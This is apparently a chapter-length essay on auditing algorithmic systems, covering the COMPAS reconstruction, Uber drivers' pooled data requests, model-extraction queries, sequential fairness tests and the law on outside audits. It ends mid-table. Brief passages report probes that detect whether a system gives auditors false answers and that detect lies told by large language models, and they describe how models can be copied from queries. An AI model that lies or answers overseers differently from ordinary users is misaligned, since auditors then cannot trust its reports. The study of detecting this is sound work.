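Northpointe replied in 2016 that COMPAS predicted equally well for both races. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, note that the company used its own definition of fairness to reject each claim of racial bias. The reporters' figures partly support the company. Of the people with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. In both groups, COMPAS put a person who reoffended in a higher risk category than one who didn't about 62% of the time. A separate rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluded that the reporters had used faulty statistics and not shown that COMPAS was racially biased.

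Northpointe and ProPublica measured different things, and an imperfect score cannot in general satisfy both measures when the groups' arrest rates differ. But ProPublica also made a claim about the formula, based on a logistic regression that predicted who got a medium or high score from race, age, sex, earlier crimes, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. With the other inputs held constant, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score for general reoffending, and 77% more likely for violent reoffending. Unlike the error rates, these percentages depend on whether the regression includes the right inputs in the right form.

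### Tracing the effect of age

Rudin and colleagues tried to recover part of the formula from the same records, with some probation data added. They started from an equation in Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which gives the violence score before the software converts it to the 1-to-10 scale:

raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

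The guide leaves out the weights (the w's). The last three inputs are *subscales*, each combining several questionnaire answers. The researchers could work out eight of the nine items for history of violence and three of the five for noncompliance, but none of the 12 for vocation and education. The general score also uses a substance abuse subscale, and they had none of its ten items.

Other researchers had fitted a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that imitates a system, to the inputs available. Rudin and colleagues objected that a surrogate makes up for missing inputs by misusing the ones it has. If young defendants are more often out of work and the records don't mention work, the surrogate will attribute the effect of unemployment to youth. They looked instead for defendants to whose scores the missing answers should have added nothing:

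1. In the equation, only the two ages lower the score. Every other input raises it or leaves it alone.
2. At any given age, then, the lowest possible score belongs to someone who has just been arrested for the first time and has the least risky answers on every subscale.
3. The researchers plotted each defendant's raw score against age and traced the lower edge of the cloud of points.
4. If the printed equation were exact, that edge would be a straight line.

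The edge is curved, and for the violence score it falls by 0.205 points a year up to about age 22, by 0.070 a year until the mid-thirties, by 0.040 until about 48 and by 0.026 after that. Aging from 18 to 21 lowers the score by about 0.62, more than twice the drop between 50 and 60.

The method needs at least one person at most ages to have had the least risky answers, including the answers the researchers couldn't see. If nobody over 60 in the data had the best possible answers about work, for example, the edge would be too high at those ages and would look curved even if the true relationship were straight. Only about 100 people define each curve. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, the preprint of the same study, give two reasons to trust the method. Several people of the same age often had exactly the same lowest score, which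 would be an odd coincidence if their hidden answers differed. The curve also barely moved when the researchers used no more than 150 people of each age, so its shape did not come from having more young defendants in the data.

### How an effect of race can appear or disappear

ProPublica's regression put defendants into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. It treated everyone within a band as the same age, although the score falls fastest with age among the youngest defendants. Black defendants in Broward County had a median age of 27, compared with 33 for white defendants.

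In a hypothetical example, a score ignores race and flags 80% of defendants aged 18 to 20 and 40% of those aged 21 to 24. Among defendants under 25, 60% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants are 20 or younger, so the score flags 64% of Black defendants and 52% of white defendants in that group. A regression that treats everyone under 25 as one age group will attribute the 12-point gap to race, even though it comes entirely from age.

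Rudin and colleagues got a similar result for race when they repeated the regression, so they disputed the interpretation, not the calculation. They showed that the age bands fit poorly, but not how much of the 45% the bands explain. Their preprint also wrongly said that the reporters had assumed a linear effect of age, which the published version corrected to three bands.

Missing inputs can create an apparent effect of race in much the same way. The COMPAS questionnaire asks how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage. If Black defendants more often answered "harder", and the regression has no information about jobs, it will attribute the effect of that answer to race. The formula could still be unfair, because a question about jobs can be a proxy for race, and an auditor would want to know how many points it adds. But the auditor can't tell from the records whether the cause is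 a harmful proxy, which is a fault in COMPAS, or badly chosen age bands, which are a fault in the audit and call for a different response.

A real effect can also look negligible. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the general score and tried to predict the remainder with and without race as an input. Adding race reduced one model's typical error from 0.521 to 0.506, and they concluded that COMPAS depended at most weakly on race once age and criminal history were accounted for.

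That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. If a trait splits people into two equal groups and shifts the score by *d* points, adding it to a model lowers the squared error by d²/4. Here the squared error fell by 0.0154, which corresponds to a shift of about 0.25 points. Being four and a half years younger adds the same amount to the score of a defendant under 33. This estimate is rough because the groups were not equal and race overlaps with the other inputs. Still, a gap of that size could move someone near a cut-off into a higher category. The missing answers about work and drugs might explain anywhere from none to all of the gap.

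The preprint also reports results for a fully transparent rule, which predicts a new arrest for anyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. The gap for COMPAS was 21 points, so age could plausibly account for a large part of it but probably not all. The 805 Black defendants who got a medium or high score and were not arrested again bore the same burden whichever input was responsible.

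### What the developer said about the reconstruction

Two of the company's researchers, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, responded to the published paper. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes them as calling the equation in the guide "a clearly informal description" and reports their statement that variable transformations were beyond its scope. The company did not confirm the age curve, but its response is consistent with one. Rudin and colleagues replied that practitioners and reporters could easily take a printed equation at face value, as they had.

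The company also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. They had noted in the preprint that COMPAS appeared to use arrests, but had expected charges to give similar results. They had also been surprised to find that the scores seemed to depend only weakly on criminal history. When they reran the analysis of the general score with arrests, a somewhat clearer lower edge appeared, so counting charges had probably made the dependence look weaker than it was.

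The number of inputs was also disputed. Critics had said that all 137 answers COMPAS collects feed the risk score. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, which answers a different study, equivant says that most of them are used to assess a defendant's needs. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26.

The reconstruction could not explain individual scores. One man with 22 earlier arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, had a violence score of 1, the lowest possible. A clerk may have entered his history wrongly, or the formula may work differently from what the guide implies. Defendants face the same uncertainty about their own scores. Glenn Rodríguez found a mistake on his COMPAS form after a parole board denied him parole, but he could not show that it changed his score because the formula was secret. The software is still in use,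 and *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* tests its accuracy again, at a jail in New Mexico.

### Uber drivers pool their files

The COMPAS reporters relied on Florida's open-records laws, which cover a sheriff's office. To study a private company, auditors can ask people to request their own records from it. In Britain and the EU, anyone can make a *data subject access request*, a legal demand for a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. Auditors can combine the files of a few hundred drivers to learn how a pay system treats its workforce, which a single driver's file can't show.

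Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, used this method to study Uber. The company used to calculate fares from time and distance and keep a fixed commission, at first 20% and later 25%. It introduced *dynamic pricing* in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the UK by that summer. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip with place, time and other factors, some of which Uber has not disclosed. The app doesn't show drivers what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask. One driver who did ask learned that a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32.

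Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, made the requests on the drivers' behalf. 258 UK drivers volunteered their data, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. A typical response contained 40 to 45 files from different parts of Uber's systems. The researchers, all at the University of Oxford, wrote a program that cleaned the files on a laptop in the non-profit's office. They removed names and other identifying details before pooling the data on their own computers.

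The researchers worked out what the data columns meant from Uber's guidance and drivers' weekly earnings reports, then checked their interpretation with drivers and organisers. At a session with 15 drivers, they showed early charts and asked what was worth measuring. The drivers wanted to know about pay, Uber's share of the fare, and time spent waiting for work.

Drivers particularly valued a chart that showed hourly pay in two ways. Uber counts working time from when a driver accepts a trip until the passenger gets out. An employment tribunal, whose view the Supreme Court upheld in 2021, also counted the time a driver spends logged in and available. Average hourly pay after inflation fell 3% on Uber's definition, from £37.01 in the year before dynamic pricing to £35.91 in the year after, and 14% on the tribunal's, from £22.20 to £19.06. These figures don't deduct fuel, insurance or maintenance.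 An auditor who took Uber's definition along with its data would have missed most of the decline.

### Joining the files, and a column that changed its meaning

To calculate Uber's share of each fare, Binns and colleagues needed both the passenger's price and the driver's pay. These were in separate files with no trip number to connect them, so the researchers matched them by timestamp. If a £20 fare and a £14 payment belong to the same trip, Uber's share is 30%. They could check the older records against Uber's commission rate, which was public at the time, and the commission charges in the files always matched it.

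From February 2022 the data failed the check. The "original fare" column kept its name but stopped matching what passengers had paid, and the commission charges disappeared from the payments file. Uber was changing its payment arrangements at the time, partly to comply with the Supreme Court ruling. The column matched passengers' fares again after dynamic pricing arrived a year later, as drivers and customers confirmed. The researchers excluded the intervening year from this part of the analysis. Without the check, they could have published a year of meaningless figures as a change in Uber's behaviour.

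Binns and colleagues could not reliably link passenger discounts or charges such as road tolls to particular trips. Uber deducts these when it calculates its own share, so its figures are not directly comparable with theirs.

### Why the average hid the change

After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, its median share of the fare per driver rose from 25% to 29%. Uber said that its share had remained stable, which was true of the mean, still 25%. Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips, but on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid, which pulled the mean down. The median shows what happened to a driver in the middle.

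Uber also took a larger percentage of the fare on more expensive trips, so its mean percentage per trip understates its share of the total passengers paid. If it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its mean share is 25%, but it has kept £17 of the £50 paid, or 34%. Binns and colleagues calculated that, before its other costs, Uber kept £8.47 for each hour a driver spent on trips between January 2020 and February 2022, and £11.70 after the change, a rise of 38%. They describe adjusting hourly pay for inflation but not these amounts, and British prices rose quickly between the two periods, so the real increase may be smaller.

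Of the 114 drivers with records for the full year before and the full year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups did not clearly differ in working hours or experience. Those who earned more tended to accept a slightly larger share of the trips they were offered.

### Old trips as a guide to new pay

Drivers complained that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. Binns and colleagues tested this by training models on trips from one year and using them to predict pay in another. They gave the models more than 60 variables, such as distance, duration and time of day, and scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

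A model trained on 2021 trips predicted 2022 pay well (R² of 0.84), but one trained on 2022 trips failed completely on 2023 pay (R² of −54). Pay under dynamic pricing did follow a pattern, since a model trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay with an R² of 0.89. The researchers conclude that what drivers had learned over the years was no longer a reliable guide to pay, although drivers might learn the new pattern in time.

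The full results are more mixed. A model trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024 trips, almost as high as the one trained on 2023, and models from 2016 and 2017 also did fairly well. If dynamic pricing had made old knowledge useless, these models should have failed too. An R² of −54 means some predictions were far off, which can happen when a column changes meaning between the training year and the test year. At least one column did change in 2022. The collapse in 2023 is therefore weaker evidence about drivers' experience than the figures for pay and Uber's share.

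### Real consequences, uncertain causes

The 258 drivers are a small fraction of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers. They had signed up with an organisation that campaigns for drivers, so they may have had more problems with Uber than most. They were slightly younger than other drivers, with a similar split between men and women. Only 4%, or about ten people, were women, too few to tell whether the system pays women and men differently. The comparison of 114 drivers also leaves out those who quit during those two years, some perhaps because their pay had fallen.

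Binns and colleagues say their study cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay or waiting time. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed over the same period, and drivers may have changed how they worked. Several drivers blamed the long waits on recruitment, which could have lowered hourly pay even under the old system. The changes in Uber's share are easier to attribute to dynamic pricing, because under a fixed commission the share could not vary from trip to trip.

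An experiment of affordable size could not have produced these findings. Ali and colleagues showed that Facebook's software used a picture invisible to people to choose an audience, but they could show this only for ads they had paid for themselves. Records cover the decisions that actually affected people's lives. Auditors can use them to count the defendants a county wrongly rated as risky, or to add up a driver's earnings over a year. These totals include the effects of habits and circumstances that an experimenter would never think to simulate.

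Auditors can sometimes learn more about cause without running an experiment if a change reaches some people before others. Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London first. Suppose hourly pay fell by £3 in London after the switch, and by £2 over the same months in cities still on the old system. The £1 difference would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of dynamic pricing, provided that pay in the two places would otherwise have changed by the same amount. However, most of the drivers in the study worked in London, and Uber never announced when each region switched. A list of those dates and more volunteers from other cities would make such records far more informative about cause.

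Even then, an auditor would struggle to tell from records whether Uber offers two drivers different pay for the same work, because two drivers in the records almost never face the same choice at the same moment. Uber's chief executive has told investors that the company wants to offer "the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. To test for personalised pay, the auditor would need drivers with different histories to wait in the same place and log every offer they receive.

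## How much can be recovered: theory and simulation

Suppose an agency scores claimants on three yes-or-no inputs, a, b and c, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. An auditor can submit any case and see its score, but does not know the formula:

score = 10 + 4a − 2b + 6c

The auditor submits four cases. Answering no to everything gives a score of 10. Changing only a to yes gives 14, changing only b gives 8, and changing only c gives 16. If the auditor knows that the rule is *additive*, so that each input adds or subtracts a fixed number of points regardless of the others, these four scores are enough to work out the whole formula. The starting score is 10, and the weights of a, b and c are the differences from it, which are 4, −2 and 6.

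Now suppose the agency adds another 5 points when a and c are both 1. None of the four cases had both, so the auditor gets the same answers and works out the same formula. For a claimant with a and c but not b, that formula predicts 20, but the true score is 25.

| a, b, c | Submitted? | Additive rule | Rule with the extra 5 points | Flagged at 15 or more, under either rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
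| 0, 0, 0 | Yes | 10 | 10 | No |
| 1, 0, 0 | Yes | 14 | 14 | No |
| 0, 1, 0 | Yes | 8 | 8 | No |
| 0, 0, 1 | Yes | 16 | 16 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 0 | No | 12 | 12 | No |
| 0, 1, 1 | No | 14 | 14 | No |
| 1, 0, 1 | No | 20 | 25 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | No | 18 | 23 | Yes |

One more query could reveal the extra points, and eight queries would cover every case. Real systems have too many inputs to test every case. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, an auditor needs 31 queries to recover an additive rule, 466 if any two inputs might interact, and more than a billion to try every combination. As long as one case remains untested, another rule could fit all the answers so far and give a different score in that case. The auditor can therefore single out one rule only by assuming something about its form. Sometimes there is good reason for the assumption, as in France, where Cnaf has published that its model is a logistic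 regression.

Testing can still show how common the exceptions are. If an auditor draws 300 realistic cases at random and the recovered formula predicts every score correctly, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the formula fails for no more than 1% of such cases. In a city with 30,000 people on welfare, 1% is 300 people, and they might all belong to the same group.

### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

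Many systems give people only the decision. Suppose the agency flags everyone who scores 15 or more and the auditor sees only the flags. The two rules then look identical even after all eight queries, as the last column of the table shows. The auditor can't determine the weights either, because the original formula would flag exactly the same people if a were worth 1 point instead of 4, or if every number in the formula and the threshold were doubled.

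An auditor can learn more when the system has numeric inputs. If the system uses income, for example, the auditor can vary it until the decision changes, then switch on another trait and see how far that point moves, which shows how much income the trait is worth. But finding the point to within a thousandth of the range takes about ten yes-or-no answers, and the auditor has to repeat the search for each trait.

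*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) turned this kind of reasoning into practical methods for recovering deployed models from queries, and later work builds on these methods. Theorists had already studied how to learn a rule from yes-or-no answers. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that commercial prediction services revealed much more than yes-or-no answers, because they reported a probability with each answer.

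For a logistic regression, such as the French benefits model, the recovery works almost exactly as in the example. Anyone who sees the probability *p* can turn it back into the raw score *r*:

r = ln(p / (1 − p))

A model with *d* inputs has *d* weights and a starting value, so *d* + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for all of them. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and at most 113, to copy models of this kind. The copies agreed with the originals on every case they tested.

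They also copied models they had trained in their own accounts on two commercial services. Copying two logistic regressions on Amazon took 650 and 1,485 queries, and copying two decision trees on BigML took 1,150 and 4,013. A decision tree has no weights to solve for, so they used the reported probability to identify the path a case had taken through the tree, then changed one input at a time to find where the path changed.

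For a small neural network with 2,225 unknown values, a copy made from 1,112 queries agreed with the original on 98.2% of realistic cases but only 94.3% of cases drawn evenly from all possible inputs. With 11,125 queries, both figures were above 99.9%. An auditor with few queries should therefore trust a copy least for unusual people. Tramèr and colleagues still matched several kinds of model on more than 99% of possible inputs when they used only the final answers, without probabilities, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

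In these experiments, the copy had the same form as the original. An auditor who wrongly assumes an additive rule will recover the wrong formula no matter how precise the answers are.

### Close imitations with different reasons

An auditor who does not know the form of a rule can fit a surrogate model. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) distinguishes global surrogates, which imitate a system across all its inputs, from local ones, which imitate it only for cases similar to one person's. A local surrogate can be simpler than a global one and match the original more closely, but it explains little about decisions in dissimilar cases.

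A surrogate can predict scores well and still get the reasons wrong. Return to the additive formula, and suppose that a means "born abroad" and c means "failed a language test". Among the people in the auditor's data, 95 in every 100 have either both traits or neither. The auditor fits this surrogate:

score = 10 − 2b + 10c

The surrogate is exactly right for the 95 people in every hundred whose two traits match, and 4 points off for the other five. If half the people have each trait, and b is unrelated to the other two, the surrogate's R² is about 0.97. Being born abroad makes no difference in the surrogate, but the real system adds 4 points for it. A controlled input test would immediately reveal those 4 points if run on the real system, but not if run on the surrogate. An auditor who has only records has to rely on the five people in every hundred whose two traits differ.

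In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) train one transparent model as a surrogate for a risk score and a second to predict what happened to the same people. If the surrogate adds more points for youth than the outcome model does, the score may be harsher on young people than the outcomes justify. The method needs no queries, and they applied it to COMPAS, among other systems. They also devised a statistical test for missing inputs, which indicated that ProPublica's data probably lacked at least one important input to COMPAS. This supports Rudin and colleagues' objection to fitting surrogates to those records.

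Two good imitations of the same system can also describe it differently. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, November 2026) reports how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited 32 models that predict death or disability after a stroke. It could submit any case and see the raw score, but nothing inside the model. Its surrogates had a median of 128 terms, including about 25 interactions between inputs, and a mean R² of 0.976. An analyst's surrogates had 42 terms, including two interactions, and a mean R² of 0.959. Both sets are close imitations, but an auditor would draw very different conclusions from them about which inputs interact.

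Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 models. Eight of these models scored patients with a particular combination of characteristics far too low, which is the same kind of hidden rule as the extra 5 points. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times and found all eight of these flaws every time. Across all 24 models, it found 23 of the flaws, and the one it missed was the smallest of its type. A script written for the purpose found all 24.

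Those results show that enough queries can reveal hidden interactions in practice, though the conditions were favourable. The flaws were large, the instructions named the kinds of problem to report, and the AI could score many cases at once. The AI also reported far more problems than the researchers had planted. Of the 1,089 reports Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of those described real but small effects, though 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. An auditor who uses an AI this way should query the system again to check each report before accusing anyone.

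### Access, data and computing power

Many fairness audits only require the auditor to measure a gap between groups, not to recover the rule. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho tested which resources help most with this measurement. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data, adjusting the training to produce a wide range of gaps in selection rates. Each classifier had five inputs, including the person's group.

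A second neural network, called a *probe*, served as the auditor. The researchers trained it on 1,155 classifiers whose gaps they had already measured, then tested it on 253 others. It based each estimate on 4 to 100 queries and their answers. The researchers varied the probe's size from about 500 to 200,000 adjustable values, as a measure of computing power. They also varied its access, from the yes-or-no decision alone to the raw score and then the classifier's three layers of intermediate calculations.

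| What the auditor has more of | Fall in the average error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Computing power | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Queries, with a probe of at least 10,000 values | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Access to the classifier's internals | 0.01 to 0.03 |

A fall of 0.10 means the estimate is, on average, 10 percentage points closer to the true gap. Data and computing power therefore helped considerably more than access. As Goyal and colleagues point out, this is likely because a gap in selection rates is the difference between two averages of the system's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs.

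The benefit of computing power is harder to apply to real audits. An auditor can calculate selection rates by counting and dividing, which takes almost no computing, whereas the probe had to learn to do something similar from examples. With 100 queries, the smallest probes had so much input to handle that their layers shrank to one or two units, which would make a larger probe look especially useful.

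The classifiers were also much simpler than most deployed systems, and a real auditor doesn't have 1,155 similar systems whose gaps are already known. The comparison's charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, so a typical run would do worse. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to a model like Rotterdam's, with 315 inputs. The finding that outputs matter most for measuring a gap is more likely to carry over, because a gap is defined in terms of outputs.

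Goyal and colleagues got a different result when the probe had to detect whether a reported answer was the classifier's real response to a query. They measured success with the AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing scores 0.5. With access only to yes-or-no decisions, the probe stayed at about 0.5, however much data or computing power it had. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the last layer 0.06 and the first layer 0.05. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.7, so false answers were easier to detect, but detection was still unreliable.

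A deployer might answer auditors differently from ordinary users, so auditors should compare the answers they get with independently gathered records.

Access also mattered most in a third task, detecting lies by four large language models. A probe trained on 100 transcripts with access to one internal layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 for one trained on 3,000 transcripts without internal access. But even with full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on new kinds, so an auditor with more access may still miss unfamiliar problems.

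### Knowing when to stop

Field tests usually fix the number of cases in advance. This wastes queries when the gap is large, because the answer may be clear long before the end. But an auditor who checks an ordinary significance test after every query, and stops at the first positive result, will raise false alarms far more often than the test's stated 5%. A *sequential test* uses stopping rules designed for repeated checking.

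*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tested such a method on models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, allowing a gap of up to 5 percentage points between men and women. After each query, the auditor takes the best-fitting explanation in which the gap exceeds this tolerance and the best-fitting one in which it does not, and compares how likely each makes the results so far. If the first makes them at least 16 times as likely as the second does, the auditor declares a violation. If the second makes them at least 4.75 times as likely as the first does, the auditor declares the model compliant. Otherwise the auditor sends another query, up to a limit of 4,000.

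Suppose the system selects 40 of the first 100 men and 20 of the first 100 women. The gap in the sample is 20 percentage points, but these results are only about 15 times as likely if there is a violation as if there is none, so the auditor keeps sampling.

The researchers ran every test 20 times. They tried the method on selection rates and on *equal opportunity*, which requires the system to select the same share of men and women among those who truly qualify. Some of their results, with the average number of queries used, were:

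| Measure and true gap | Decisions only | Probabilities | Raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates, 17.2 points | Violation, 191 | Violation, 94 | Violation, 77 |
| Selection rates, 9.2 points | Violation, 2,349 | Violation, 2,157 | Violation, 708 |
| Equal opportunity, 2.0 points | Compliant, 2,711 | Compliant, 1,060 | Mostly undecided |
| Equal opportunity, 7.5 points | Mostly undecided | Mostly undecided | Mostly undecided |

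Large gaps take few queries to establish, while gaps near the tolerance may exhaust the query budget. Using raw scores considerably reduced the number of queries needed to test selection rates, but did not reliably reduce it for equal opportunity. The score-based tests also compare the groups' average scores instead of the decisions people receive, and a system can give two groups different average scores and still select them equally often.

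Using fewer queries also left more runs undecided. When the gap in selection rates was 9.2 points, the decision-only test found the violation in 15 of 20 runs and was undecided in the other five, while a fixed test with 4,000 queries was right every time. For the equal opportunity gap of 7.5 points, the sequential test was right in only four runs and undecided in 16, while the fixed test was again right every time. This last comparison is unfair because the fixed test used all 3,362 people in the pool from which the researchers had calculated the true gap, so it could not have been wrong.

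Unlike Pitsiorlas and colleagues, *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes tests that guarantee a maximum rate of false alarms, even if the auditor chooses each query based on earlier answers and stops whenever they like. In these tests, the auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and bets against the claim that the system complies, at odds that give no advantage if the claim is true. If the system complies, the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20, so an auditor who declares a violation only on reaching £20 has at most a 5% chance of wrongly accusing it, however often they check.

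### Counts, records and invented people

Deployers often prefer to hand over data rather than let outsiders query a system, and privacy law may limit what they can share. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (*Access Denied*, 2025) simulated audits to see how the form of the data affects estimates of a gap between groups. They trained one model to predict whether people released from prison in Georgia would reoffend and another to predict whether people in New York State had public health insurance. They gave a simulated auditor progressively worse data and compared the results with a full audit.

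The auditor did well with only the counts of right and wrong predictions for each group. Adding random noise to the counts to protect people's privacy did little harm to the audit unless the noise was extreme or the sample was small. Counts like these have already served as legal evidence. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used them to compare how the tax authority's model for detecting childcare benefit fraud affected men and women, without querying the model or seeing its inputs.

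Individual records allow more kinds of analysis, but small samples and incomplete records can mislead. When the true gap in the prison data was 7 percentage points, the wrong group appeared disadvantaged in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and in 25% of samples of 500. If the auditor had to run the model on records that lacked an important input, the estimated gap could be far too small. Incomplete records for only the disadvantaged group also distorted the results.

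Synthetic data was the least reliable. Zaccour and colleagues tried four ways of generating synthetic people, and wherever the real data showed a gap, the synthetic data understated it. Data from one generator suggested equal treatment whether the true gap was small or large. The researchers had created the large gaps by reassigning people to different groups, so the errors in a real audit could be smaller. Still, the result is consistent with the Rotterdam investigation, where the synthetic data reversed the gap between men and women. Synthetic people can be useful test cases for a real system, but they are a poor basis for estimating how it treats the population.

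An auditor without the model's outputs can try to train a replica on the available records. In the simulations, this worked about as well as having the outputs, provided the auditor knew the type of model and its settings and had enough data left over for the audit. For the prison model, this required about 160% more data. Outsiders seldom know a model's settings, and a replica trained with the wrong ones, like other imitations, may base its outputs on different factors from the original.

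### Whether black-box access is enough

Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs, and Casper and colleagues argue that it is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Both can be right, because the minimum may not be enough for every audit. The study of access, data and computing power, which Cen co-wrote, suggests that whether black-box access is enough depends on what the auditor is trying to find out.

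Cen and Alur's position fits well when auditors want to measure a gap in selection rates or answer any question that can be tested with controlled inputs. For selection rates, good counts or records may even make queries unnecessary. Seeing inside the model may add little in these cases. When Liu and Yang let GPT-6 Astra see the weights of two neural networks, its surrogates had a mean R² of 0.951, compared with 0.947 when it could only query the networks.

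Casper and colleagues' position applies to questions about cases nobody has tried, about whether the answers are genuine, and about which part of a system to repair. Someone reading the code could find the extra 5 points in a single line, while an auditor who can only submit queries would have to think of trying that combination. Access to internals doesn't answer every question either, because the weights of a large neural network can't be read the way a line of code can.

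Cen and Alur's argument that queries expose few trade secrets is reasonable when a system returns only a decision and limits the number of queries. But the work on copying models shows that an outsider may be able to copy a simple model with a few dozen queries if the system returns exact probabilities. A deployer that withholds its weights to prevent copying would gain little if it gave auditors unlimited access to those probabilities.

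## What the law allows an outside auditor to do

An auditor who queries a lender's website has to consider computer misuse law, the site's terms of service, copyright and trade secrets, even if they send only the 41 or so queries that Tramèr and colleagues needed to copy a logistic regression. Neither the US nor the EU has a general right of audit that settles all of these issues. Different laws also apply to querying a system, decompiling a program and demanding a file from a government, so an auditor who complies with one law can still face liability under another.

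### Querying a live system

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms of service counted. If it did, many of the audits that Sandvig and colleagues described in 2014 could have been crimes, because most terms forbid fake accounts and automated data collection. Sandvig and several others sued the government over this in 2016.

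In *Sandvig v. Barr*, decided in March 2020, a federal judge in Washington, D.C. held that violating a public website's terms of service is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He reasoned that site owners could otherwise define crimes through their terms. The two remaining academic plaintiffs, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, planned to post fictitious jobs and job-seekers on hiring sites to test whether the sites' rankings discriminated. Because the Act did not make breaking the sites' terms a crime, the judge did not decide whether the Constitution protects such research.

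The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The court held that people exceed their access only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. It left open whether a contract can put an area off limits or only a technical barrier can. An auditor who types invented details into a form that anyone can fill in is therefore fairly safe from prosecution, but one who gets around a password is not. In 2022 the Justice Department also told its prosecutors that fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites do not by themselves justify charges, though a later administration can withdraw that policy.

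The company can still sue for breach of contract. The data firm hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles, and in 2022 a federal appeals court found that this probably did not break the computer misuse law. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and an order to stop collecting the profiles.

A contract claim against an auditor depends partly on whether the auditor agreed to the company's terms. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not forbid the company Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out. The ruling helps an auditor who studies public search results but not one who needs accounts, because opening an account usually means accepting the terms. The company also has to show a loss. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that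 had collected posts for its reports, and sought compensation for lost advertising revenue. Another California judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for what it had published, and X appealed the dismissal.

A company can also close an auditor's account without filing a lawsuit. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded the political ads they saw. Facebook cited its privacy commitments to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator. The regulator replied that those commitments did not prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research.

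### Taking a program apart

Coding agents have made it much easier to turn a compiled program back into readable code, but they have not changed who is legally allowed to do it. Decompiling makes a copy of the program in another form, which normally only the copyright owner may do.

US courts have allowed some decompiling as fair use. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), an appeals court accepted it where the person had a legitimate reason and no other way to reach the parts of a program that copyright does not protect, such as how it works. An auditor looking for a discriminatory rule has a good argument on both points, though no court has settled the question for audits.

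A separate US rule, section 1201 of the Copyright Act, forbids bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, which may include the encryption on a phone app. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and one already covers good-faith security research. Bias is not obviously a security flaw, so in the 2024 round researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other harmful outputs in generative AI.

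The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption in October 2024, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. The Register accepted that the research mattered but found that section 1201 was not the obstacle. The researchers mostly submitted prompts to models on companies' servers, and they feared losing their accounts under the terms of service, which an exemption from copyright law would not have prevented. The refusal leaves more uncertainty for an auditor who has a locked copy of a program, such as scoring software on a municipality's computers. The next exemptions are due in 2027.

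The EU rules for a lawful user of a copy of a program depend on what the user wants to do with it. The main rules are in the Software Directive of 2009, and the Court of Justice of the EU clarified them in *SAS Institute* (2012) and *Top System* (2021).

| What the lawful user wants to do | Position in EU law | Can a contract forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the program and study how it behaves | Allowed | No |
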